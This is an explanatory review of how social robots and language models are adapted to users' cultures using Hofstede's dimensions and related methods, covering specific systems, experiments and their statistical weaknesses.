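# Adapting Social Robots to Users' Cultures with Hofstede's Dimensions: Methods, Evidence and Risks

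## What does it mean to adapt a robot to a culture?

Cultural adaptation means changing a robot's behaviour or language to suit the culture its designers assume a user belongs to. *S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura et al., 2026), for example, describes a greeting robot that scans a visitor's badge and looks up the nationality the visitor supplied beforehand. It bows to a Japanese visitor and says "Konnichiwa", and it says "Guten Tag" to a German visitor and invites a handshake. If the badge matches nobody in the database, the robot nods, gives a spoken greeting and keeps a cautious distance. It does not guess anyone's culture from their appearance. The robot is a cheap prototype driven from a laptop, and its builders have not yet run a study with users, so the paper does not show whether the adaptation works.

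A robot like this is a social robot, designed to interact with people through speech, gesture, expression or other social behaviour. Human-robot interaction, or HRI, means both what happens between people and robots and the field that studies it. In *Does Cultural Robotics Need Culture?*, Mansouri and Taylor (2023) recount that HRI began with physical problems, such as how a robot arm should move to hand somebody a bottle of water. Researchers turned to the social side later, as robots began to work in shops, clinics and care homes.

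Cultural adaptation differs from personalisation, which adapts to what is known about an individual, whatever their group. The *S.E.A.G.R* robot does a little of both. It chooses a gesture based on the visitor's nationality, then adjusts the gesture's size based on their facial expression. For example, it reduces a bow to 65 per cent of its normal size for someone who looks stressed.

Researchers in care robotics have proposed a more ambitious kind of adaptation. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) borrows from nursing the idea of cultural competence, the ability to meet a person's cultural and communication needs. Experts in transcultural nursing wrote three imaginary scenes for the paper. In one, a robot hugs Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at twenty, and asks whether she would prefer to be called Kyria Maria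 ("kyria" is Greek for "Mrs"). In another, instead of asking Mrs Yamada a direct question, a robot mentions that a video call with her family is possible if she likes. Notes beside the scenes mention the respect for hierarchy in Greek Cypriot culture and Japan's place among the countries that most avoid uncertainty. Both notes use terms from Geert Hofstede's model of national culture.

### Hofstede's six dimensions

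Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, worked in personnel research at IBM, which surveyed its employees around the world between 1967 and 1973. The surveys produced more than 100,000 questionnaires on pay, working conditions, job security and relations with bosses and colleagues. Hofstede recalls in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* that he first compared individual employees and struggled for a long time to make sense of their answers. He found a pattern when he compared country averages, initially for forty countries. Secretaries and engineers answered differently, but the countries ranked in the same order whether he compared their secretaries or their engineers.

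He then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. He compared countries rather than individual people, so two questions belonged together if countries with a high average on one tended to have a high average (or a reliably low one) on the other. This gave him four dimensions, which he published in 1980: power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. He added long-term orientation after working with the psychologist Michael Harris Bond, who had been doing research in China. The last dimension, indulgence, came in 2010 from Michael Minkov's analysis of the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

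*The 6D model of national culture*, on Hofstede's website, defines all six dimensions. Power distance is the extent to which the less powerful members of institutions, including the family, accept and expect an unequal distribution of power. Individualism is the extent to which people feel independent rather than part of a larger whole, and its opposite is collectivism. Masculinity concerns the emotional roles that a society expects of men and women. In a masculine society, men are supposed to be tough, and winning matters to both sexes. Uncertainty avoidance concerns anxiety about the unknown and the accompanying wish for fixed habits and rituals. People in a long-term-oriented culture see the world as always changing and prepare for the future, while those in a short-term-oriented one look to the past for moral guidance. In an indulgent culture, people think it good to follow their impulses,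 while in a restrained one they regard duty as the normal state of life.

Each dimension is scored from roughly 0 to 100. Grand Valley State University (GVSU) reprints the scores for the four original dimensions in an open textbook. The countries below recur in robot experiments.

| | Japan | Germany | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 54 | 35 | 80 | 40 |
| Individualism | 46 | 67 | 20 | 91 |
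| Masculinity | 95 | 66 | 66 | 62 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 92 | 65 | 30 | 46 |

Scores for long-term orientation depend on the edition. An older list, UNC's *Hofstede's cultural attitudes research cultural dimensions*, gives China 118, Japan 80 and Germany 31. Cyborlink's *The Hofstede Model*, a business-etiquette reference, has newer scores of 88 for Japan, 83 for Germany and 26 for the United States. Germany's score rose from 31 to 83 because Hofstede replaced Bond's data with Minkov's, which came from a different survey, not because German attitudes changed. On indulgence, Latin American, English-speaking and Nordic countries tend to score high, and East Asian and Eastern European countries tend to score low.

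A country's score only shows its position relative to other countries. Japan, which scores 46 for individualism, is collectivist compared with the United States but individualist compared with China. *The 6D model of national culture* states that the numbers have no meaning in themselves and likens its world maps to rough climate maps. Some scores exceed 100, such as Greece's 112 for uncertainty avoidance, and *Dimension data matrix*, the page where researchers download the scores, offers a version capped at 100 for those who need it.

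The scores also describe countries, not the people in them, as Hofstede himself insisted. At the country level he had considerable support, listing more than 400 significant correlations between the first five dimensions and other national data. Power distance, for instance, correlates with income inequality and respect for elders. But a robot meets one person at a time, and the IBM questions were about work, not about how close a stranger should stand or whether to bow. A designer who wants to use the scores to choose a robot's greeting or distance has to supply the link between the scores and those behaviors.

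### Hall's distinction, and why engineers like numbers

Many robot studies use Edward T. Hall's distinction between high-context and low-context communication, either instead of Hofstede's dimensions or alongside them. *Dimensional Models of Culture*, a chapter in a Canadian open textbook from KPU, describes Hall and Hofstede as the two dominant names in the cross-cultural analysis of business. In high-context communication, a speaker leaves much of the meaning implicit and the listener infers it from the situation and the relationship, whereas a low-context speaker states it outright. A robot guide could give the same advice by saying "the path on the left is shady at this hour" (high-context) or "take the path on the left" (low-context). Mrs Yamada's robot uses the high-context style. Hall's distinction is already about how people talk, so it is easier to apply to robot speech than a masculinity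 score. The field also uses Hall's proxemics, the study of the distance people keep from each other, to study the distance they keep from robots.

What Hall's distinction lacks is a table of numbers. The *S.E.A.G.R* robot shows why that matters to an engineer. It works from a list of nine nationalities with a gesture and a phrase for each; a tenth nationality needs a new row, and every further behaviour needs a new column. With Hofstede's scores the designer can write a single rule, such as "the higher the power distance, the more formal the address", and apply it to every country that has a score, which is between 76 and 93 of them depending on the dimension. Mansouri and Taylor describe the usual procedure as two simplifications, one after the other: roboticists equate culture with nationality, and then express the nationality in Hofstede's numbers. (Other disciplines define culture in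 many other ways.)

As Bruno and colleagues point out, national scores also give a robot a first guess at how to behave when it meets someone, whereas a system that learns a culture from individuals' behaviour needs a lot of time or data before it can adapt to a new one. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017), which presents the care-robot project that Bruno and colleagues were working on, reports that earlier researchers had already used the dimensions to choose a robot's words and gestures for a first encounter and to set how close it should come to the person.

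The habit has continued with language models. *Don't Box Me In* (2026) describes a framework for adapting a language model's conversation, with no robot involved. It divides each dimension into low (below 35), medium and high (above 65), and gives each level its own instruction. For high power distance, the model should phrase a push as a suggestion, not a command; for low power distance, it should speak plainly, as an equal. The framework blends the profiles of several countries with cues from the conversation instead of simply looking up one country's scores. But the cut-offs show how much precision a designer can read into the numbers. If one applied them directly to Germany, its 65 for uncertainty avoidance would count as medium and its 66 for masculinity as high. On long-term orientation, the older German score would lead the model to stress the near-term payoff and the newer one to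 stress long-term trust. *Don't Box Me In* also departs from Hofstede's definition of uncertainty avoidance. It explains the dimension as a preference for rules and predictability, although Hofstede's website expressly says that it has nothing to do with following rules.

### Why a match might help

There are two reasons to expect people to respond better to a robot that behaves like someone from their own culture. First, people tend to like and trust those who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily, and they may extend this preference to a robot that seems to come from the same place. Second, behaviour that follows familiar norms is easier to understand. For example, someone who knows what a bow means does not have to wonder what a bowing robot is doing or whether it has been rude.

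Norm-following has the broader support. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020), a review of fifty studies of culture and HRI, observes that people come to robots with expectations formed by experience, much as they do with other people. Bruno and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept roughly Hall's distances when they walked up to a robot, and one in which people preferred a robot that followed four basic social conventions as it moved over one that had no such rules. None of these findings depends on the robot having a nationality. They show that people hold robots to social norms, and since norms differ between countries, a robot that follows the local ones should do better.

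As evidence for similarity, Bruno and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dutch participants met one robot customised for German culture and another for Japanese culture. They read it as preliminary support for the idea that acceptance rises with cultural closeness. But the result fits norm-following just as well, because German manners are also closer to Dutch ones. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would need a robot that presents itself as a compatriot but breaks local rules, or one that is plainly foreign but follows them. A robot that greets users in their own language with their own gesture is both similar and norm-following, so either could explain its success.

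There is also reason to doubt that either effect is large. Hussain and colleagues concede that people who work in customer service mostly use a standard greeting, "Hello, how can I help you?", and adapt once the customer has spoken. They argue that a robot gains more from a good opening because it lacks the social awareness and conversational flexibility to recover in that way. This argument was strong when applied to scripted robots, but it is weaker for a robot that converses through a current language model and can adjust after the first reply.

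### What a test has to compare

Much research on culture and robots measures how countries differ. In one survey in the review by Lim and colleagues, 467 people of seven nationalities answered questions about their attitudes to robots and their experience of them, with the robot dog Aibo as the example. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (2018) reports an experiment in which German participants placed a robot about 65 centimetres away, farther than Arab participants did. Designers can use findings like these to identify what might be worth adapting, but the findings do not show that adaptation works. Germans may choose a greater distance when asked to place the robot and still not mind, or even notice, when it stops a little nearer.

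To find out, an experimenter has to vary the robot. A matched robot follows the norms of the user's own culture, a mismatched robot those of another culture, and a neutral robot those of no culture in particular. The standard design crosses two groups of users with two styles of robot. Suppose that AB stands for the average rating which users from culture A give to a robot with the manners of culture B, and AA, BB and BA likewise. The effect of matching is then

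½ [(AA − AB) + (BB − BA)].

Both groups are necessary. If everyone prefers B's manners by one point, the first bracket is −1, the second is +1, and the matching effect is zero. An experiment with users from B alone would have made this general preference look like a cultural one. The subtraction also removes any tendency of one group to rate everything higher.

If users rate a culturally matched robot above a mismatched one, the match may have helped, the mismatch may have done harm, or both. Suppose users rate the matched robot 5 out of 7, the mismatched robot 4 and a neutral one 5. The mismatch lowered the rating, but the matched robot did no better than a plain robot built for everybody. Most designers choose between adapting their robot and leaving it alone, so for them the comparison with a neutral robot matters most. Hussain and colleagues say that tests of their system should use a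 standard greeting as the baseline. The protocol that Bruno and colleagues proposed for care robots likewise compares a culturally customised robot with an uncustomised one, keeping everything else as similar as possible.

Neutral behaviour is hard to define, though. The *S.E.A.G.R* robot's fallback for an unknown visitor is a nod and a spoken greeting, which is almost the same as its entry for Nigeria, a nod and "Hello". A Nigerian visitor could hardly tell the matched robot from the neutral one.

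A successful match between a robot's behaviour and a user's culture is evidence for cultural adaptation in general. It supports Hofstede's model only if the experimenters derived the behaviour from his scores. Even then, the scores should work better than a simpler method, such as asking a few people from the country how they greet each other.

### What researchers measure

Questionnaires are the most common instrument. After meeting the robot, or sometimes only seeing a picture or video of it, participants rate how likeable, trustworthy, credible or humanlike it seemed and how comfortable they felt. Ratings are easy to collect and compare, but they record impressions, often formed in a few minutes.

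Researchers also measure what people do. One such measure is compliance, the extent to which people follow the robot's advice. *When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010) examined how far participants changed their decisions on a robot's recommendation, alongside their attitudes to it. Compliance is harder to fake than a rating, but higher compliance is an improvement only when the advice is good. Researchers can also measure distance, as well as adapt it. They record where participants place a robot, or how near they let it come, and usually take a shorter distance as a sign of comfort, which is risky when the groups keep different distances from everybody. More time spent with the robot can indicate interest, or just that the task was slow.

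In care, it is not enough for users to like the robot. Bruno and colleagues planned to lend Pepper, a humanoid robot, to at least thirty older people, ten each who identified with white English, Indian and Japanese culture. Each person would have the robot for 18 hours over two weeks. Besides satisfaction and the robot's perceived cultural competence, the researchers meant to measure the participants' health-related quality of life and the burden on the relatives who looked after them.

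Small samples weaken all of these measures. Among the fifty studies that Lim and colleagues reviewed, one attitude survey covered 27,801 people in the European Union, but an experiment on whether a robot's speech and gestures made it seem similar to its users had 30 participants, and two experiments on distance had 24 each. With a dozen people per culture, a few unusual people can make it look as if there is a national difference when there is none, or hide a real one.

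## How are country scores turned into gestures, greetings and distances?

A designer who starts from Hofstede's scores has to turn a few numbers for each country into a gesture, a greeting or a distance in centimetres. Bruno and colleagues call this approach top-down because it begins with information about a whole nation. Bottom-up systems begin with individual people and treat a nation as a cluster of people with similar profiles. The fuzzy-logic framework described below is top-down, and a Bayesian network from 2015 combines the two approaches. Two greeting systems, from 2015 and 2026, do not use Hofstede's scores.

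### A Bayesian network and videos of first meetings

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from "culture" to "posture" means that the probabilities of the various postures depend on the culture, so the posture table has one list for Germans and another for Japanese people. The arrows must not form a loop. The probability of any full combination of values is the product of one entry from each table:

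P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ),

where the parents of a variable are the variables with arrows into it. Once somebody fixes one variable, such as the culture, the network gives the probabilities of all the others.

Lugrin, Frommel and André (2015) built a Bayesian network for conversations between people who have just met, described in *Modeling and Evaluating a Bayesian Network of Culture-dependent Behaviors*. They used it to animate virtual characters on a screen, not a robot, though a humanoid robot's arms pose much the same problem. The network takes as input the speaker's culture (German or Japanese) and what the speaker is saying. The researchers classify each clause by function, such as a statement, an answer or a request for information, and by topic, which can be the immediate surroundings, the wider world of news and sport, or the speakers themselves.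 The network then outputs one of 32 arm postures, one of four types of gesture (such as pointing, or beating time to the speech) and a level of expressivity, which sets how large, fast, powerful, fluid and repetitive the gesture is.

In the network, Hofstede's scores directly affect only expressivity. The researchers divided the scores on five dimensions (all but indulgence) into low, medium and high, and drew arrows from these levels to expressivity. They found no clear account in the literature of how postures or types of gesture relate to the dimensions, so they connected both directly to culture, without using the scores.

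The researchers based the arrows on theory and estimated most of the probabilities from video recordings. An earlier project, Cube-G, had filmed more than twenty people in each country. Each participant spent about five minutes getting to know a professional actor posing as a fellow student. Annotators tagged what the participants said and did, and the researchers matched each of the 2,155 tagged clauses with any posture or gesture that overlapped with it in time. In the simplest case, a probability can be learned by counting. If Japanese speakers held one wrist during 40 out of 100 statements about the news (invented numbers), the probability of that posture is 0.4. But some of the Japanese speech had no translation, so the tags for function and topic were missing. The researchers therefore used expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that fills the gaps with estimates from the current probabilities,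 recalculates the probabilities from the completed data, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

The researchers had to handle expressivity separately because they had lost the data on when each gesture occurred. They learned it from 457 gestures, using culture as the only input. This is the only part of the network that uses Hofstede's scores, and the data could not show whether the scores added anything. Five dimensions with three levels each allow 3⁵ = 243 profiles, and recordings from two countries can inform at most two of them. A designer could enter Brazil's profile, but no recordings would support the result.

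The researchers tested the network with tenfold cross-validation. They trained it on nine tenths of the clauses, had it predict the behaviour in the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every clause once. The network predicted the right gesture type for 88 per cent of the clauses, but always predicting "no gesture" would have scored 89 per cent, because only 233 of the 2,155 clauses came with a gesture. When the researchers kept only the clauses with a gesture, accuracy fell to 34 per cent, which they judged no better than random.

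The network did much better with postures, choosing the right one in 61 per cent of the 1,551 clauses that had one. When the researchers entered the Germans as Japanese and the Japanese as Germans, accuracy dropped below 2 per cent, so the German and Japanese speakers in these videos clearly held their arms differently. It is less certain that other Germans and Japanese differ in the same way, because the researchers withheld every tenth clause for testing, and the training data included other clauses from the same speakers. With about twenty people per country, a few who stood with folded arms for most of the five minutes could have had a large influence on the result.

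In a follow-up chapter, *Combining a Data-Driven and a Theory-Based Approach to Generate Culture-Dependent Behaviours* (2017), the same researchers showed the network's output to 29 German and 23 Japanese viewers. Two characters held the same one-minute conversation in English, with postures and gestures that the network had generated for one culture or the other. Viewers found the characters more natural when their behaviour matched the viewer's own culture. Matching had no significant effect on responses to the other six statements, including whether the behaviour was appropriate and whether viewers liked watching. With seven statements and the usual 5 per cent threshold, one positive result could easily be chance. The researchers had run the network ten times for each culture and picked two videos by hand, avoiding any with very unlikely movements, so viewers saw some of its better output.

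### Fuzzy rules for conversational distance

Dividing scores into low, medium and high creates sharp boundaries that don't exist between the countries. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* avoids this by using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A country can belong to the individualist group to a degree of 0.7 and to the collectivist group to a degree of 0.3. These degrees are called memberships. A linguistic variable consists of a quantity, the words used to describe it, and a curve for each word that shows the membership at every value of the quantity.

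The framework accepts cultural variables of very different kinds: categories such as gender and nationality, rankings such as level of education or Hofstede's scores, and true quantities such as age and income. Once all of them are linguistic variables, a single rule can combine them. For education, the official levels already provide the words. For age, developmental psychology provides words such as "adolescent" and "adult", and the designer only has to draw the curves. Individualism has neither, so the researchers derived both from the scores of 110 countries. They then used the result to calculate how far a robot should stand from someone during a conversation:

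1. Subtractive clustering, a method that finds how many dense groups a set of points contains, found two groups of countries, one with low individualism and one with high.
2. Fuzzy c-means clustering gave each country a membership in both groups, depending on how close its score was to the centre of each.
3. Regression turned the 110 separate memberships into a smooth curve for each group. The curve is the sum of two bell shapes, μ(c) = α₁exp(−(c − β₁)²/γ₁²) + α₂exp(−(c − β₂)²/γ₂²), where c is the country's score and the regression chooses the six constants that fit best.
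4. Two rules connect the groups to the robot: if individualism is low, the distance is "close", and if it is high, the distance is "far". "Close" and "far" are fuzzy too, and cover a range of 45 to 120 centimetres that the researchers took from earlier work.
5. The program cuts the shapes for "close" and "far" down to the height of the country's two memberships, joins them, and returns the centre of the joined area as the distance.

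A simpler calculation, a weighted average with invented numbers, shows where the result comes from. Suppose that low individualism calls for 60 centimetres and high individualism for 120, and that a country's memberships are 0.25 and 0.75. The robot should then stand at

0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 120 = 105 centimetres.

Hofstede's data supply only the 0.25 and the 0.75. If the designer chooses end points of 50 and 90 centimetres instead, the distance for the same country becomes 80 centimetres. If the designer believes that individualists prefer to stand closer and swaps the original end points, it becomes 75. Hofstede's scores contain no distances, so both the end points and the decision about which group gets the larger one must come from another source.

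The researchers tested the framework on two cases, both only in software. In the first, an individualism score of 38, the average for Arab countries, gave a distance of 69.9 centimetres, and Germany's score of 67 gave 100.7. They compared these figures with the 2013 experiment, in which Arab participants placed a small humanoid robot about 65 centimetres away and German participants about 85 (not 65, as given earlier). The researchers conclude that their results agree with the experiment. The framework does put the robot closer to Arabs than to Germans, and its Arab distance is only about 5 centimetres too large, but its German distance is about 16 centimetres too large.

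The second case adds a rule that men tend to keep larger distances than women, and a "medium" distance between "close" and "far".

| | Individualism 38 (Arab average) | Individualism 67 (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 63.6 cm | 84.7 cm |
| Men | 87.5 cm | 109.3 cm |

Gender changes the robot's distance from the user by about 24 centimetres and nationality by 21 or 22, so an Arab man gets slightly more room than a German woman. The research behind the rules doesn't establish the size of these differences. The rules specify only who keeps the larger distance, and the centimetres depend on how the researchers drew the curves for "close", "medium" and "far".

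### A robot that learns German greetings

Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2015), in *A Novel Greeting Selection System for a Culture-Adaptive Humanoid Robot*, started from research on greetings. In their system, culture determines which table of greetings the robot uses. Within each table, the gesture depends on the person's gender, the location, how well the two parties know each other, and whether the person is the robot's superior, equal or inferior. The robot can bow, nod, raise a hand, offer a handshake, or hug. The researchers dropped kissing because their robot has no mouth. The robot chooses its words from a second table, which also takes the time of day into account.

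They filled the first version of the tables from published studies of Japanese greetings, turning percentages into weights between 0 and 1. Such studies leave gaps. One that compares how men and women shake hands, for instance, may contain nothing about rank. For situations missing from the table, the system uses a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates

P(greeting | situation) ∝ P(greeting) × P(feature₁ | greeting) × P(feature₂ | greeting) × …

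The method is "naive" because it treats features such as gender and location as unrelated. The conference version of the work, *A novel culture-dependent gesture selection system for a humanoid robot*, explains that the method needs little data and can handle missing data. The researchers also wanted to avoid coding categories as 0, 1 and 2, since a method that treats those codes as quantities would distort the results.

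The robot then learns from the people it greets. After each greeting, the person rates how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. The system multiplies the weight of that greeting by 1 + r × l, where r is a reward (negative for a rating of 1 or 2) and l is a learning factor that shrinks over time. If the rating is 3 or lower, the person also names a better greeting, and the system multiplies that greeting's weight by 1 + l. Suppose a bow has a weight of 0.6 and a handshake 0.4 (invented numbers again), with r = −0.5 and l = 0.4. If a visitor gives the bow a low rating and names the handshake as better, the bow's weight falls to 0.48 and the handshake's rises to 0.56, so the next person in the same situation gets a handshake.

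The researchers loaded the Japanese tables into ARMAR-IIIb, a humanoid robot in Karlsruhe, and had it greet 18 Germans in 30 encounters. An operator entered details of the situation and triggered the greeting as the visitor came round a curtain. The robot cannot bend forward at the waist, so it could only approximate a bow. Over the encounters, bows became much rarer and handshakes more common. Hugs, which were not in the Japanese table, appeared after some visitors suggested them.

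To measure the change, the researchers added up the squared differences between the weights in two tables. By this measure, the final gesture table was closer to a table based on studies of German greetings, which they had kept aside for checking (0.324), than to the Japanese table the robot started with (0.636). They do not report the initial difference between the Japanese and German tables, so it is unclear how much of the gap the robot closed. The gesture table also has 36 situations, more than the number of encounters, and the researchers could not stage some of them, such as meeting a complete stranger as a colleague at work.

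Even so, thirty encounters is far less than the long time or large body of data that Bruno and colleagues expect a bottom-up system to need, although the robot did need a questionnaire after every greeting. In the system's Japanese table, the choice of gesture depended strongly on how well the two parties knew each other, which a country score cannot capture. A robot with one number for Japan would greet a stranger and a close friend the same way unless its designer added information about familiarity from another source.

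### A table of nine nationalities

Hussain and colleagues use the simplest technique of the four. The cultural layer of their badge-reading robot looks up a gesture and a phrase for the visitor's nationality, with no calculation or learning. The robot greets a visitor from India with a namaste, invites one from Brazil to shake hands and says "Olá", and gives one from the United Arab Emirates a spoken greeting with no gesture.

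The robot greets anyone between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away, whatever their nationality. Culture does not affect how the robot performs the gesture either. Only the visitor's facial expression does, by scaling the gesture's size and duration by the same factor.

Hussain and colleagues based the table on earlier research on culture and robots, not on Hofstede's scores. They cite two works for it, one of which is a greeting experiment with Egyptian and Japanese participants. Egypt is not among their nine nationalities, so that experiment can support at most the row for Japan. They chose the scaling factors and distance limits through what they call design reasoning informed by the literature, and have yet to run the user studies that should check them.

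### From a value to a movement

Hofstede's dimensions describe values, so designers have to decide which robot movements express them. China scores 80 on power distance, for example, and a robot there could show respect by bowing more deeply, standing farther back, speaking more softly, or waiting for the person to speak first. The choice also depends on the robot's own rank, which the country score doesn't reflect. A robot that carries trays might defer to the user, while one that passes on a doctor's instructions might be expected to speak with authority.

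"Synthetic cultures", imaginary societies that Hofstede and two co-authors described in a 2002 book of exercises and stories, helped Lugrin and colleagues turn country scores into expressivity. Each takes one end of one dimension to an extreme. People in the extremely masculine culture are loud and like physical contact, direct eye contact and animated gestures. People in the extremely feminine one do not raise their voices and take up little room. These descriptions connect values with movements, but they are exaggerations for teaching, not measurements of how real people move.

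The videos also seem to conflict with the theory. Japan scores 95 on masculinity and Germany 66, so on this dimension alone the Japanese speakers should have gestured more expressively, but in the recordings the Germans did. The other four dimensions may have the opposite effect, but two countries are too few to separate the effects of the dimensions. The researchers learned the network's probabilities from the videos, so it reproduces the German and Japanese behaviour correctly whether or not the theory is right, but its predictions for a third country would depend on the theory alone.

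The rule in the *framework for Culture-aware Robots* that individualists keep a larger distance rests on very few measurements. The researchers cite two earlier works for it, including the experiment with Arab and German participants that they then used to check their results. Agreement on the order of the two groups was therefore almost guaranteed. Comparing two groups also cannot show that individualism explains the difference in distance, since any other difference between Arab countries and Germany would fit just as well. A stronger test would use countries that were not used to form the rule. For example, the framework would place a robot farther from an American user (individualism score 91) than from a Japanese user (46), but the researchers did not check whether either would want this.

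The two greeting systems avoid the problem because they don't derive greetings from cultural values. Trovato and colleagues use studies of how Japanese people greet each other and ratings from Germans who met the robot, both of which are direct evidence about greetings. Hussain and colleagues base their table only on the literature. *Designing an Experimental and a Reference Robot* (Recchiuto, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2019) describes how the CARESSES project's care robots likewise keep greetings and distances for each culture in a knowledge base that draws on experts' advice, and adjust them to the individual. But someone has to collect this information for each new country.

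Degens, Endrass and colleagues (2017), in *'What I see is not what you get'*, directly tested the step from values to behaviour. The team included Gert Jan Hofstede, a co-author of later editions of Hofstede's main book, so a misunderstanding of the model is unlikely to explain their results. They wrote scenes in which a student asks a professor for more time on an assignment, and scripted both characters from the synthetic cultures. A "masculine" student wants to improve the work, speaks directly and makes large, fast gestures. A "feminine" student has missed the deadline because of a family event, speaks more softly and makes smaller gestures. The researchers expected viewers from masculine countries to find the masculine characters more appropriate.

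In the first experiment, the researchers analysed the answers of 65 viewers from Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Thailand. Viewers from the two masculine countries, Germany and Japan, did not differ significantly from viewers from the two feminine ones in how appropriate they found the characters. The groups did differ significantly when the researchers regrouped the viewers by individualism, pairing Germany with the Netherlands and Japan with Thailand. German and Dutch viewers found the masculine student more appropriate, and Thai viewers the feminine one.

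The researchers chose this grouping after looking at the data, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. Across their two experiments, they also found some of the expected differences between masculine and feminine countries. The scenes suggest a reason for the unexpected result. The designers meant the family event to show a caring character, but viewers may have seen a student who puts family before personal achievement, which is close to Hofstede's definition of collectivism. Viewers' interpretations of the characters' motives did affect how they judged the scenes.

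## How do language models adapt what a robot says to a culture?

Trovato and colleagues' robot could only choose its words from a table. A newer robot can generate its replies with a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue any text it receives. The robot's software transcribes what the user says, adds a standing instruction (the system prompt), sends both to the model and reads the reply aloud. Language models now also help robots plan and carry out tasks, as Ng and Kasneci (2026) describe in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*.

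A designer who wants such a robot to suit a culture can say so in the system prompt. Telling a language model to answer as, or for, a member of a given culture is called cultural prompting.

### What goes into the prompt

The simplest prompt names a country. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used the instruction "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question" and changed only the country. The model draws on whatever it associates with that country. A designer who wants more control can list the country's six Hofstede scores, as *Don't Box Me In* does, or describe the scores in words. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) takes the second approach, describing China as "highly hierarchical" and "moderately collective", and Germany as "moderately equal" and "highly individualistic".

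If a culture is described in words instead of scores, the model doesn't have to interpret a number such as 80. But the designer has to choose the words, and they can change the meaning. For example, Liu and her co-authors translate low uncertainty avoidance as "risk-taking", although Hofstede defined the dimension by anxiety about the unknown.

Suppose a care robot has to remind someone to take a blood-pressure tablet at eight o'clock. The replies below are invented examples, not a model's output.

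| The prompt describes the user's culture as | The robot might say |
|---|---|
| highly hierarchical, moderately collective | "Good morning, Mrs Chen. Dr Lin has asked you to take your blood-pressure tablet at eight. Your family will be glad to hear that you are looking after yourself." |
| moderately equal, highly individualistic | "Morning, Anna. It's eight, so your blood-pressure tablet is due. Would you like it now or after breakfast?" |

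Besides changing the tone, the second reply lets the user delay the tablet, which may not be safe. A scripted robot can make this mistake only if someone writes it into the script. With a language model, the designer has to set the drug, dose and time separately from the wording, so that a prompt about manners cannot change them.

Luther and Brown's prompt also differs from what a robot needs, because it tells the model to play a Japanese person rather than talk to one. Mrs Yamada's robot can be considerate without pretending to be Japanese.

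Cultural prompting could succeed in three ways. The model might answer surveys as people in a country do, speak in a way those people find fitting, or help users more, for instance by being easier to understand or by helping them remember to take their tablets. Success in one doesn't guarantee success in another, and most of the evidence concerns survey answers.

### Imitating a country's survey answers

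Luther and Brown gave eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the 24 questions of Hofstede's 2013 survey. Each model answered the survey fifty times with no country in the prompt and fifty times for each of six countries. The researchers then calculated scores from the average answers with Hofstede's formulas. For power distance the formula is

35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C,

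where m07 is the average answer to question 7, and so on, and C is a constant. Question 20, for example, asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. To compare a model with a country, Luther and Brown added up the gaps between their scores on all six dimensions. Dividing their totals by the number of models and dimensions gives the average gap in points:

| | Gap with no country in the prompt | Gap with the country in the prompt | Models closest to the country they were playing |
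|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 | 19 | 4 of 8 |
| India | 27 | 21 | 4 of 8 |
| Iran | 24 | 24 | 4 of 8 |
| Japan | 35 | 28 | 2 of 8 |
| China | 35 | 29 | 1 of 8 |
| France | 27 | 31 | 0 of 8 |

Across all six countries, the prompt reduced the average gap from 28 points to 25. The last column compares each model's scores with those of all six countries. Only 15 of the 48 combinations of model and prompt were closest to the right country, compared with 8 expected from guessing. Every model that played a French person scored closer to the United States than to France. With no country in the prompt, five of the eight models were closest to the United States, including both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

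The prompt for Japan changed GPT-5's scores substantially, but their total distance from Japan's scores hardly changed. Japan scores 54 for power distance, and the prompt moved GPT-5 from 14 to 84. Japan scores 46 for individualism, and GPT-5 went from 78 to −4. Both changes were in the right direction but much too large. On masculinity, where Japan scores 95, GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction, from 68 to 22. A robot using this model might treat a Japanese user far more formally than Japan's power distance score suggests.

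The distances are rather fragile. If the average answer to one question changes by one point on a five-point scale, the dimension's score moves by 25 to 40 points. Luther and Brown also set the constants so that the middle of the models' results on each dimension would be 50. Other constants would shift all the models' scores together and could change which country each model seems closest to. Since Hofstede's scores are only relative, changes between prompts are more informative than the distance from a published score.

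A robot's conversations are more like giving advice than answering a survey. For *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 dilemmas for each of five dimensions (all but indulgence), partly using GPT-3.5. In one, a medicine protects a family with weak immune systems but makes the person asking for advice very ill. Taking it counts as the collectivist choice and refusing it as the individualist one. The researchers gave the dilemmas to five models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, for 36 countries. They either told the model to imagine that it came from the country or asked in that country's language.

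The researchers then correlated each country's score with the share of answers that favoured one end of the dimension. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. When the prompt named the country, the correlations for individualism ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across the five models. For long-term orientation, they were all close to zero, because the models recommended the long-term option more than 80 per cent of the time regardless of the country. For power distance, four of the five were negative. GPT-4o produced the only strong correlation, 0.71 for individualism, when the researchers prompted it in widely used languages without naming a country.

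Naming a country in the prompt and using its language can also have different effects. On uncertainty avoidance, GPT-4's correlation with countries' scores was 0.39 when the prompt named the country and −0.35 when the researchers used the country's language instead. A robot that speaks German to a German user therefore may not give advice that matches German scores. Some of the models' answers also relied on national clichés.

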